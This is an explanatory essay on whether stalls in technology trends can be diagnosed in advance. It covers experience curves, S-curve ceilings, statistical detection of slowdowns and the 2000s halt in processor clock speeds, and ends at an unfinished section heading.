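# Can a stall in a technology trend be diagnosed in advance?

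## What is a technology trend, and what counts as a stall?

A technology trend is the path, over years or decades, of some measure of what a technology can do or what it costs. Many such paths improve steadily for a long time, and then some keep improving while others slow down, stop or reverse. Solar panels and nuclear power are convenient to compare because they started almost together. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the Vanguard I satellite went into orbit in 1958 with solar cells as a power supply. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of one watt of solar capacity at about 1,910 dollars in 1956 (in 2013 money) and 0.82 dollars in 2013, a fall by a factor of roughly 2,330. Over much the same period, the cost of American nuclear electricity doubled or tripled, and for several decades experts' forecasts of US nuclear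 costs were too low by a factor of about three.

### Choosing what to measure

A trend metric is the quantity someone chooses to track, and that choice can determine whether there is a stall to explain. No single number captures a technology. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and that people also care about its looks. They compared 62 technologies by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, mostly because this measure can be applied to products as different as beer and memory chips. They concede that it is crude. The unit itself can also change over time, as a transistor on a modern chip is different from the stand-alone part that used to go by that name.

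The trend also depends on which parts of a technology are measured. The 2,330-fold fall is for the solar module alone, and Farmer and Lafond note that the rest of a solar installation has not become cheaper as quickly in recent years. A household buying a complete rooftop system would therefore see a slower decline than someone buying only modules.

A trend can also track either an average or a record. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a collection of long data series from a group that studies the future of AI, includes both. The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors, which was flat from 1940 to 1970, depends on what farmers buy and run. The greatest altitude reached by a human depends on one crew on one day. A record like this can never go down, so it cannot show reversals. After the last Apollo crew returned in 1972, nobody left low Earth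 orbit for half a century, yet the altitude record stayed flat at its 1970 value.

Bounded metrics cause the most confusion. A test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has to flatten even if the ability behind it keeps growing. Suppose the odds that a machine answers a question correctly start at even and double every year. Its yearly scores are 50, 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 per cent. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3, which looks like a stall on a chart even though the odds kept doubling. Tracking the odds, or switching to a harder test, removes the apparent stall.

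Not every bound is an artefact of this sort. The efficiency of a power station is also a percentage, but physics sets its bound, and a harder test would not remove it. Unit cost can halve any number of times without reaching zero, so it has no built-in floor on a logarithmic scale, though the price of raw materials may set one.

### Three curves

Forecasters mostly describe progress with one of three formulas. The simplest is exponential improvement over time,

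$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting cost, $t$ the number of years and $\mu$ the yearly rate of change, negative if the cost is falling. Solar modules have fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, which makes $\mu$ about −0.105. At that pace something that costs 100 dollars today costs 90 next year, 81 the year after and 35 after ten years, and its price halves every six and a half years or so. On a logarithmic scale the path is a straight line and a stall shows up as a bend.

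A famous example of a technology trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had doubled about every year since 1959, and he expected this to continue for at least another decade (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*). In the later version of the law, the number doubles every two years, which is growth of about 40 per cent a year. Economists now use "Moore's law" loosely for any exponential trend over time.

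The experience curve replaces the calendar with production. Theodore Wright, studying aircraft in 1936, found that cost fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. As a formula,

$$C(x) = C_1 x^{-w}$$

where $x$ is cumulative production, $C_1$ the cost of the first unit and $w$ a constant for the technology. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) gives the same law for performance, with a positive exponent, so that speed or quality can take the place of cheapness. One doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, and the percentage that comes off, $1 - 2^{-w}$, is the learning rate.

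A learning rate can be calculated from two points. If the thousandth unit of a product cost 100 dollars and the eight-thousandth cost 51.20, production doubled three times between them. Dividing the logarithm of the cost ratio (100/51.20) by the logarithm of the production ratio (8) gives $w = 0.322$. The learning rate is $1 - 2^{-0.322}$, or 20 per cent, which means the cost fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, from 100 dollars to 80, then 64, then 51.20. With real data, analysts fit a line through many noisy points, and the fit is sometimes good. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the example of Ford's Model T, for which the fit was good for a period.

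Moore's law ties progress to time and Wright's law ties it to cumulative production, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. If cumulative production grows exponentially, at a logarithmic rate $r$ per year, the experience curve becomes an exponential trend with $\mu = -wr$. Devendra Sahal, an economist of technology, pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of their 62 cases. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products.

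The difference matters, though, for identifying stalls. If the cumulative output of the product with the 20 per cent learning rate doubles every two years, its cost falls by about 10.6 per cent a year. If the market then matures and the next doubling takes ten years, the yearly fall drops to 2.2 per cent. A chart of cost against time would show a severe stall, even though cost is still falling by 20 per cent with each doubling of production. More production might not revive such a trend, because the experience curve may not be causal. Lafond and colleagues list several doubts, including that cheaper goods sell more, so falling costs can increase production, and that other researchers have found technologies that improved a great deal before many units were made.

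Neither formula has an end built into it. The third one does. The logistic curve, the commonest kind of S-curve, is

$$Y_t = \frac{L}{1 + a e^{-bt}}$$

where $Y_t$ is performance, $L$ is the ceiling, $a$ fixes where the curve starts and $b$ how steeply it climbs. Growth is slow at first, fastest at half the ceiling, and then dies away. (The test score above is a logistic curve with $L$ at 100 per cent.) Other S-curves turn earlier. The Gompertz curve, also popular with forecasters, is steepest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling.

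The ceiling has little effect on the early data. Two technologies might both start at a performance of 1 and at first nearly double each year, even though one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three years they would have reached 7.5 and 7.9, a difference smaller than ordinary measurement error. After ten years they would have reached 91 and 506. Someone who fits an S-curve in year three is therefore mostly guessing at $L$, unless the ceiling is known from another source, such as physics. If it is known, the useful figure is the headroom, the ratio of the ceiling to the present value. A technology at 12.5 with a ceiling of 100 has a headroom of eight, or three doublings.

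### Slowdowns, plateaus and reversals

A stall is a lasting fall in a metric's rate of improvement, and stalls vary in severity. The record energy of particle accelerators kept rising between 1930 and 2010, but AI Impacts marks a clear slowdown that began in 1960 and lasted 20 years. The longest bridge span plateaued in 1937 for 45 years. A stall can also be a reversal, in which the metric gets worse, as the cost of American nuclear power did.

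There is no agreed length of time after which a stall counts as lasting. AI Impacts identified its plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and included some of only five years. The efficiency of steam power stations shows why duration is hard to use as a test. Progress stopped for five years in 1933, for another five in 1943, and again in 1960, after which it had not resumed when the series ended in 1970. Two years in, these three episodes would have looked much alike. The land speed record has had standstills of 12, 24 and 27 years, all of which ended. So a chart alone cannot show that a stall is permanent. That claim needs a reason why progress cannot restart, and the reason has to come from knowledge of the technology.

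Sometimes a trend restarts because the underlying technology has changed. The maximum intensity of artificial light stopped rising in 1943 and stayed flat for 17 years. The laser then raised it ten-billionfold in 16 years, before it stalled again in 1976 for another 19 years. The lamps of the 1940s were a component technology, meaning one particular way of producing light. The maximum intensity from any source is an aggregate trend, which can continue after a component technology reaches its limits. Someone who correctly predicted the limits of lamps could therefore still have been badly wrong about how intense artificial light would become.

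Sahal had a theory of why improvement in a component runs out. He used the term "technological guidepost" for a basic design that sets the direction for later work, an idea from his 1981 book that he took up again in Sahal (1985), *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues*. Engineers keep the essentials of such a design and add small improvements, often by making it bigger. According to Cantley and Sahal (1979), *Who Learns What?*, every line of development eventually meets a limit, either inside the machine or in its surroundings, where simple enlargement no longer works and the form has to change. Farm tractor engineers found ways past one limit after another, but the machine generally became more complicated as a result. Once the best version of the basic design exists, further progress requires a new guidepost.

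This account is attractive and fits the stop-and-go look of many series, but it is weak as a forecasting tool because "the best version" is far easier to recognise afterwards. Even the beginning of a guidepost can be hard to identify. Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, examined 143 aircraft designs and found that two celebrated ones, the propeller-driven DC-3 and the Boeing 707 jet, set off a run of scaled variants only inside the firms that made them. Scaling across the wider industry came after later, re-engineered models, the DC-4 and the Boeing 767. The 767 entered service more than twenty years after the 707.

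### Causes, dates and confidence

Running out of a design's possibilities is a description of a stall more than an explanation, since the possibilities may run out for several reasons. Six causes account for most of the cases that historians and economists discuss:

- A physical limit stops a trend when the metric nears a value that the laws of nature do not let anyone pass, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine.
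- Buyers may already have all the performance they can use, so that nobody will pay for more.
- Regulation and safety requirements can add cost and delay, or rule out the use in which the improvement would appear.
- A monopoly, or a market with a single dominant customer such as a defence ministry, can take away the pressure to improve.
- Rising complexity makes each further gain cost more effort than the one before.
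- Cost disease sets in when wages rise across the economy and the tasks whose productivity grows slowly take up more and more of the bill.

This list is incomplete. AI Impacts also mentions shifts in research effort, and several of the plateaus it identifies fall during the Second World War, when engineers had other priorities. Causes can also act together, but they are worth separating because they call for different responses. More funding may overcome complexity, and a legislature can repeal a rule, but neither can remove a thermodynamic limit.

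A useful diagnosis has to name the cause of a stall and give a range of dates for it. Plateaus are so common that anyone can safely predict that nearly any trend will eventually level off, but an investor or a ministry can do very little with that prediction. Even a warning that names the right cause is, for most purposes, a false alarm if it comes thirty years early.

It needs a confidence as well, because trends are noisy and bad luck can pass for a stall. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift, in which each year's shock stays in the series for good. If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock and $m$ the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is

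$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term reflects future shocks, and the second reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the drift. With shocks of 10 per cent, five years of data and a ten-year horizon, the typical error is a factor of about 1.7. A cost 70 per cent above the forecast would therefore be unremarkable even if the underlying trend had not changed. Real shocks tend to come in runs, which makes the typical error larger still.

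Farmer and Lafond used this kind of calculation to estimate a roughly 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their estimate includes a date and a probability but no cause. In the years before 2009, the cost of solar power had been rising, and Nagy and colleagues report that people in the industry blamed more expensive materials, among other things, and expected the rise to be short-lived. They gave a cause and a rough duration but stated no probability, and prices soon fell again, as they had expected.

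## How often do trends stall, and can the numbers alone give warning?

The AI Impacts collection gives a rough idea of how common stalls are. Its eleven series contain 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average and the plateaus 21. The longest period of progress lasted 78 years and the longest plateau 53.

The yearly risk of a stall is the number of stalls divided by the number of years in which one could have begun. Twenty-three periods of 20 years make about 460 years of progress, and 18 stalls in 460 years is about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, an improving trend has a one in three chance of stalling within ten years and slightly more than an even chance within twenty. At least 14 of the 18 plateaus ended before the data did, in some 376 years without progress, so the yearly chance of a restart was also close to 4 per cent.

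These rates are crude and probably overstate the risk of a stall, for several reasons. Some of the series come from Sahal's 1981 book and the rest from AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in technology, and a series with a sudden jump is likely to have flat stretches on either side. Eight of the eleven series track records, which stay flat until the record is broken. Two of the "plateaus" are the particle accelerator slowdowns, and four others began between 1939 and 1945. Without those six plateaus, the rate falls to 2.6 per cent a year, or a little under one in four over a decade.

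Other problems push the opposite way. Apart from the accelerators, the survey counts only full stops, so it mostly misses trends that slowed to half their old pace but continued. Several runs of progress were still going when their data ended, so the average of 20 years underestimates how long progress lasts. Dividing 460 by 18 gives nearly 26 years. Even if the sample were perfect, 18 events would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 6 per cent a year. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a technology could reasonably start from a chance of a quarter to a third that it will stall in a given decade, without putting much weight on that figure.

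### Forecasting as if nothing will break

Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift does not include stalls, because its drift is constant. Frequent large breaks in trends would make its forecasts unreliable, so its forecasting record is indirect evidence about how often trends stall.

They tested it by hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year, hid all later data, estimated the drift from the last five yearly changes in cost, and compared the forecast with what happened. They repeated this for every possible starting year and every horizon up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

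The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula in the previous section predicts. With five years of history, the term $\tau + \tau^2/m$ equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty, so the typical error is about nine times larger at twenty years than at one. Once the horizon is longer than the history, not knowing the true drift adds more error than future shocks do. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts for independent shocks, and Farmer and Lafond could match them only by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

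Some of the trends broke, and the forecast errors include those breaks, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test properly. If drifts changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. More than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Occasional stalls would produce that pattern, though few of the series are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

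The 53 technologies are what remained of an initial 66 after 13 were dropped because their improvement over the whole series was not statistically significant. Those 13 included crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have applied that filter, because it requires data from later years. It would probably have excluded a product that became cheaper for ten years and more expensive for the next ten, which is the kind of case a warning system needs to catch. The backtest therefore shows how predictable technologies are when they go on to improve, and it understates the risk that they won't.

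Experience curves beat time trends only narrowly, even though Lafond and colleagues gave them the true future production figures, which no real forecaster has. The advantage is small because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs in output. By their formula, if output grows by about 10 per cent a year, cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as output does. On a logarithmic scale, it rises almost in a straight line over time. The two methods would disagree most when production slows sharply, but Nagy and colleagues report that annual output rarely fell much in their data. The experience curve might give warning during a sharp slowdown, but these tests include too few to tell.

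More elaborate formulas did not improve the forecasts. Of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues compared, the one that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final ranking. Predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Even the better formulas leave a wide range of uncertainty. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

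For a young technology the range is even wider. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the electrolysers that split water to make hydrogen, points out that the learning rate of a new technology is either impossible to measure or very uncertain. The analyst also has to decide whether learning happens locally or worldwide, how it is spread over the components, and whether rival designs share it, and a short cost series is not enough to determine any of these.

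### Steps instead of curves

Many technologies do not follow a single S-curve, so fitting one and looking for where it flattens is an unreliable way to predict a stall. Sood and Tellis, two marketing scholars who tested the idea in 2005, describe many periods of no progress followed by large spurts of improvement. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which kept improving every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in front. An analyst who fitted an S-curve during the stagnation would have wrongly concluded that the technology was mature.

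Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this observation into a forecasting model. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year for 25 technologies, including lamps, printers, computer memory and car batteries. Their "step and wait" model predicts a flat stretch and then a jump. It estimates how long the flat stretch will last and how large the jump will be from the technology's own history and data on the other technologies. They held back the last five years of data and tested how well several models predicted them. The table gives the median error when each model used only the performance data.

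| Forecasting rule | Median error (log scale) | Roughly equal to a miss of |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 27% |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 31% |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 57% |

A forecast of no change was more accurate than both the exponential and the S-curve. Adding facts from outside the series, such as the number of competing technologies, cut the step-and-wait model's error to 0.13, but the exponential's error was still 0.30 with the same facts.

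This is consistent with the success of the random walk because the two tests measured different things. Average cost moves a little almost every year, but the best product on the market stays the same until somebody launches a better one, so a five-year forecast of "no change" is often exactly right.

The average wait between steps ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps, and it was five years or more for 12 of the 25 technologies. A five-year flat stretch, which the AI Impacts survey counts as a plateau, is therefore ordinary for about half of them. A sensible warning rule would compare a flat stretch with the technology's usual wait. If steps arrived purely at random, only one wait in twenty would exceed three times the average. A warning set at that threshold would come after just under four years for magnetic storage and 59 years for incandescent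 lamps.

S-curves are also unreliable for forecasting research activity. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) forecast the number of scientific papers in technical fields, which measures activity, not performance. For most fields, an S-curve did about as well as a standard time-series method. For a minority of emerging fields, its percentage error was about a hundred times larger, and they recommend the simpler time-series method. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and write that no method is generally accepted as the best.

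### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Suppose, though, that a technology really does follow a logistic curve. Its proportional growth rate is then

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $y$ is performance, $L$ the ceiling and $r$ the rate at which it would grow if there were no ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is 1 per cent below the exponential rate. At a tenth of the ceiling it is only 10 per cent below, so a technology that would otherwise improve by 20 per cent a year improves by about 18. At half the ceiling, growth has fallen by half. Getting from a tenth to a half takes $\ln 9 / r$ years, or about 3.2 of the original doubling times. For a technology that doubles every two years, little more than six years separate a barely visible slowdown from a severe one.

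In principle the ceiling can be calculated early. Three exact readings at equal intervals, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, determine it:

$$L = \frac{y_2\,(y_1y_2 + y_2y_3 - 2y_1y_3)}{y_2^2 - y_1y_3}$$

The formula is sensitive to small errors in the readings because its denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. The technology from the previous section starts at 1, nearly doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of 100. Its readings after one, two and three years are 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48. The formula gives a ceiling of exactly 100 from the unrounded values. If the last reading is 2 per cent too low, it gives 48, and if the reading is 2 per cent too high, it gives no ceiling. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Achterberg and Van Mieghem apply the term to logistic forecasts of epidemics, where a good fit to the data so far does not guarantee a good prediction.

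More data points help, but they have to extend far up the curve. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports about 35,000 fits that he and Alain Debecker made to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the ceiling is known to within 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. That accuracy is decent, but it comes when only one doubling is left before the ceiling. The rule is also somewhat circular, because nobody can tell that the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling. And the simulated data came from true logistic curves, which real technologies may not follow.

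Modis (2007) writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that, after more than 15,000 fits of his own, he found every fitting program biased towards a low ceiling. Noisy data make the bias worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later. He reasonably defends that miss as within the expected error. But a method that tends to place the ceiling too low will also tend to warn of stalls too early.

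Forecasters have to use judgement even before they fit a curve, because they must choose which data to fit. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He thinks the right choice depends on whether the company is a passing phenomenon or a permanent one, which is what a forecaster would want to learn from the curve.

### Lessons from epidemics

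During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people fitted curves to growing numbers and could check their forecasts within months. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) collects some of the results. S-curves fitted the Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect. One data scientist's curve for American cases in April 2020 fitted very well at first, then stopped fitting. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 put the worldwide peak in late October and the eventual total at 14.12 million infections. The actual total was at least ten times that.

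In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied why this is so hard by fitting a model in which a lockdown removes people from circulation to Spanish epidemic data up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted the data well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26 per cent chance that the epidemic would peak under the measures then in force. The epidemic peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome does not show that the estimate was wrong.

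Their explanation of the bend matters most for technology. In their model, a weak lockdown moves the epidemic from fast exponential growth to slower exponential growth, and a strong one makes it shrink. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend alone is not enough to tell which is happening. A technology trend that starts to bend may likewise be approaching a ceiling or settling at a lower but steady rate of growth. An S-curve fitted to the bend will have a ceiling either way, because an S-curve can only slow down by approaching one.

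Castro and colleagues also say that the uncertainty persists even with perfect data. They generated error-free readings from their own model, with settings under which the epidemic would not come under control, and the fit still gave a 3 per cent chance that it would. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their fitting method still allowed for noise, as it must for real data. Without that allowance, exact readings from a curve of known form would fix the whole path, as the three-point formula does for a logistic. The comparison with technology holds for the arithmetic of bending curves but not for the speed of change, since the growth rate of an epidemic under lockdown can change within days.

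### How long a slowdown takes to show

An analyst can give up on predicting a stall and simply try to notice one promptly. How long that takes depends on the size of the yearly improvement, $\mu$, and the noise, $\sigma$, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the rate of improvement suddenly halves. After $n$ years, the average yearly change has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The gap between the old rate and the new one is $\mu/2$, and it reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

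$$n = \left(\frac{4\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

Detecting a halving in the rate of a fast, fairly steady trend, with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, takes less than three years. Detecting a complete stop takes a quarter of the time, because the gap between the old and new rates is twice as large. The table applies the formula to five of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost, $\mu$ | Noise, $\sigma$ | Years to detect a halved rate | Years to detect a full stop |
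|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4 | 1 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 11 | 3 |
| Danish wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.05 | 25 | 6 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 36 | 9 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | over 200 | over 50 |

Even if solar prices stopped falling entirely, it would take nine years to confirm the stall, nearly half the length of an average plateau in the AI Impacts survey. Part of the reason is that solar costs rose temporarily before 2009. That false alarm raised the estimated noise, which makes a real stall harder to recognise.

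Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be noisier, which limits how much sooner a slowdown in them can be detected. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the noise $\sigma$ rose with the improvement rate $\mu$, roughly as $\sigma = 0.02 + 0.76\mu$. For a technology on that line, $\sigma/\mu$ never drops below 0.76, so a halving of the rate takes at least nine years to detect, however fast the technology improves. A halving could be detected sooner in transistors only because their improvement was unusually steady for its speed.

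The figures in the table are also optimistic. They mark the point at which the expected gap reaches the threshold, and luck will hide the slowdown from about half of the observers who look at that moment. They treat shocks as independent, and the carry-over that Farmer and Lafond found would nearly double the times. They also take the old rate as known exactly, when in practice it has its own error. If the old rate comes from $m$ years of data, the condition becomes

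$$\frac{1}{n} = \left(\frac{\mu}{4\sigma}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{m}$$

For solar modules, the first term on the right is 1/36, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, which makes the right-hand side negative. The history before the break is too short, so no amount of waiting afterward would confirm a halved rate at this standard. Most measures of AI capability are only a few years old, so they have the same problem unless their yearly variation is very small relative to their rate of improvement.

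A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. Even at two standard errors, an analyst watching 50 unchanged trends should expect about one to look like a slowdown at any given time. Long flat spells also occur by chance. With solar's drift and noise, the price has about a 7 per cent chance of being no lower after five years even though the trend is intact. That chance rises to about 13 per cent if shocks carry over as strongly as Farmer and Lafond's best match implies.

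Collecting data more often would not reveal a slowdown much sooner. In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them, so monthly prices give almost no more information about it than yearly ones. Comparing several similar series would help more, as crop scientists can do with yields from many countries. If nine technologies with solar's drift and noise slowed down together, and their yearly shocks were independent, a halved rate would show up in four years instead of 36. But technologies similar enough to slow down together usually share materials, suppliers and customers, so their shocks tend to coincide too.

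## When is a physical limit close enough to stop a trend?

A known ceiling removes much of the guesswork of curve fitting. If a metric stands at $y$, its ceiling is $L$ and it doubles every $T$ years, the time left is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{L}{y}$$

The number of doublings a technology has left is the base-2 logarithm of its physical limit divided by its current level. A technology at a twentieth of its limit has 4.3 doublings left, so if it doubles every two years, it will reach the limit in 8.6 years. The trend must stall by then, and it normally slows sooner.

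A forecaster watching a fast trend needs only a fairly rough estimate of the ceiling. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than estimated, the technology gains $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, further doublings, which take 6.6 years in this example. For a metric that doubles every 40 years, the same error adds more than 130 years. It is harder to determine whether the forecaster has chosen the right ceiling.

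Some ceilings come from laws of nature, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine. Others come from a material, such as the temperature at which a steel weakens, or from a design, such as the widest lens a particular machine can hold. People can raise a material or design ceiling if they find a substitute they can afford, much as breeders can raise a crop's maximum yield under ideal conditions. The formula gives an equally precise date for all three kinds of ceiling.

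### Why processor clocks stopped getting faster

For decades, processor makers raised the clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, largely by shrinking transistors. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) explained why shrinking worked so well. Its rule, now called Dennard scaling, divides the voltages and every length in the transistor by a factor $\kappa$, and multiplies the concentration of added impurities by $\kappa$. The electric fields inside then stay the same, so the smaller device behaves like the larger one. The team built transistors at two sizes, a factor of $\kappa = 5$ apart, and the measurements agreed with the rule.

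In practice $\kappa$ was about 1.4 per generation of chips, with these results:

| Quantity | Changes by | With $\kappa = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltage, capacitance | $1/\kappa$ | 0.71 |
| Switching speed | $\kappa$ | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch (capacitance × voltage²) | $1/\kappa^3$ | 0.36 |
| Transistors per unit of area | $\kappa^2$ | 2 |
| Heat per unit of area | $\kappa^2 \times \kappa \times 1/\kappa^3$ | 1 |

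Each generation brought twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, and the chip got no hotter. This required lowering the voltage each time. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only to $1/\kappa$ of its previous value, and the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation.

Voltage could not fall forever because of leakage. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height is the threshold voltage. Electrons in a warm material have a spread of energies, so a few always get over the barrier even when the switch is off. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, or roughly

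$$I_{\text{leak}} \approx I_0 \times 10^{-V_{th}/100\ \text{mV}}$$

where $I_0$ is a constant and $V_{th}$ the threshold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. At 200 millivolts it is a million times larger. The spread of energies depends on the quantity $kT/q$, about 26 millivolts at room temperature, in which $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. Engineers can change only the temperature. To divide the threshold by another four in this way, they would have to run the chip at about 75 kelvin, colder than boiling liquid nitrogen, and for most computers the refrigeration costs far more than it gains.

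In their 1974 paper, Dennard and his colleagues had already identified leakage below the threshold as the one area where the device fails to scale. But the threshold voltage could still be lowered a long way then, and anyone who had predicted an early end to faster clocks because of leakage would have been wrong for a quarter of a century.

The headroom formula fits this case well in hindsight. Lowering the threshold voltage from 800 to 200 millivolts takes two halvings, or about four generations at $\kappa = 1.4$. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until chips reached features of 0.5 micrometres in the mid-1990s. It then fell in step with feature size for four generations, until the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001. However, the 200-millivolt limit comes from a trade-off rather than a hard physical barrier.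 Below roughly that level, lowering the threshold wastes more energy in leakage than it saves in switching, and somebody working in 1990 would have had to estimate where that point was.

Besides lowering voltage, designers kept clock speed on trend by cutting the work into shorter steps. Clock speed doubled with each generation although transistors got only 1.4 times faster, and the shorter steps provided the other factor of 1.4. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. This extra speed broke Dennard's rule, and heat per unit of area rose about thirtyfold. Made with the same technology, the Pentium 4 would have been about six times as fast as the older i486 but would have used 23 times the power. Air cooling can handle about 130 watts per chip, and the leading processors were close to that by the early 2000s.

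### What engineers said in 2001

In February 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned the industry's main circuit conference that, without a change in design, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). Engineers from other companies joked about the warning, according to The Register's *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001), but others shared his concern. Corcoran (2001) reported that the most powerful processors could draw more than 1,000 watts by 2004 if nobody rethought chip design, and quoted an engineer at National Semiconductor who expected to be "frying eggs" on them.

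Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, got the cause of the stall right and its date nearly right. He wrote that "business as usual" would not work and recommended putting several processors on one chip, which is what the industry did. But the paper ends with a forecast that was badly wrong, predicting clock speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz in 2010. He had reason to be bold, since Intel's 1989 forecast for 2000 had turned out far too low.

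The industry's joint roadmap, to which more than 800 people contributed, had the same split. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng 2002), a presentation by the chair of the roadmap's design group, says that clock speeds would no longer double with every generation. Cycles shorter than about 14 to 16 gate delays were impractical, so reducing the number of gate delays per cycle could provide less than one more doubling. The roadmap's tables nonetheless had clock speed rising from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016, on the assumption that transistors would keep getting faster by 17 per cent a year.

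Other rows of the roadmap's tables show what the clock forecast required. Supply voltage would have to fall to 0.4 volts by 2016, and the threshold voltage in high-performance chips to 21 millivolts by 2010, which is less than the thermal voltage, $kT/q$. Leakage would rise a thousandfold. The roadmap contained the physics of the stall, but the clock forecast a few pages away did not account for it.

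Naffziger (2006) reported in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* that clock speeds had levelled off near 4 gigahertz. The 2001 roadmap's forecast for 2010 was therefore almost three times too high. The 1999 roadmap's forecasts were closer, at 3.5 gigahertz for 2004 and 4.15 for 2005, according to Design & Reuse. The 2001 edition raised the 2005 figure to 5.2.

*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comparison of successive roadmaps posted on an online forum, found that the forecasts stayed far too optimistic through the 2005 edition. Only in 2007 did the roadmap add the maximum allowable power to its reasons for slower clocks, and it then cut expected growth to about 8 per cent a year. The comparison makes a fair point in the industry's defence. The roadmap listed targets for suppliers, many of them marked as having no known solution, and a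 target is supposed to be ambitious. Dennard, asked by email whether the early figures had been wishful thinking, declined to judge and replied that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He was right about the odds. A chipmaker that had believed every earlier warning would have fallen behind, and the roadmap's readers had no column telling them which warning to take seriously. (Computing as a whole kept improving after clocks stopped.)

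### Steam plants and the strength of metal

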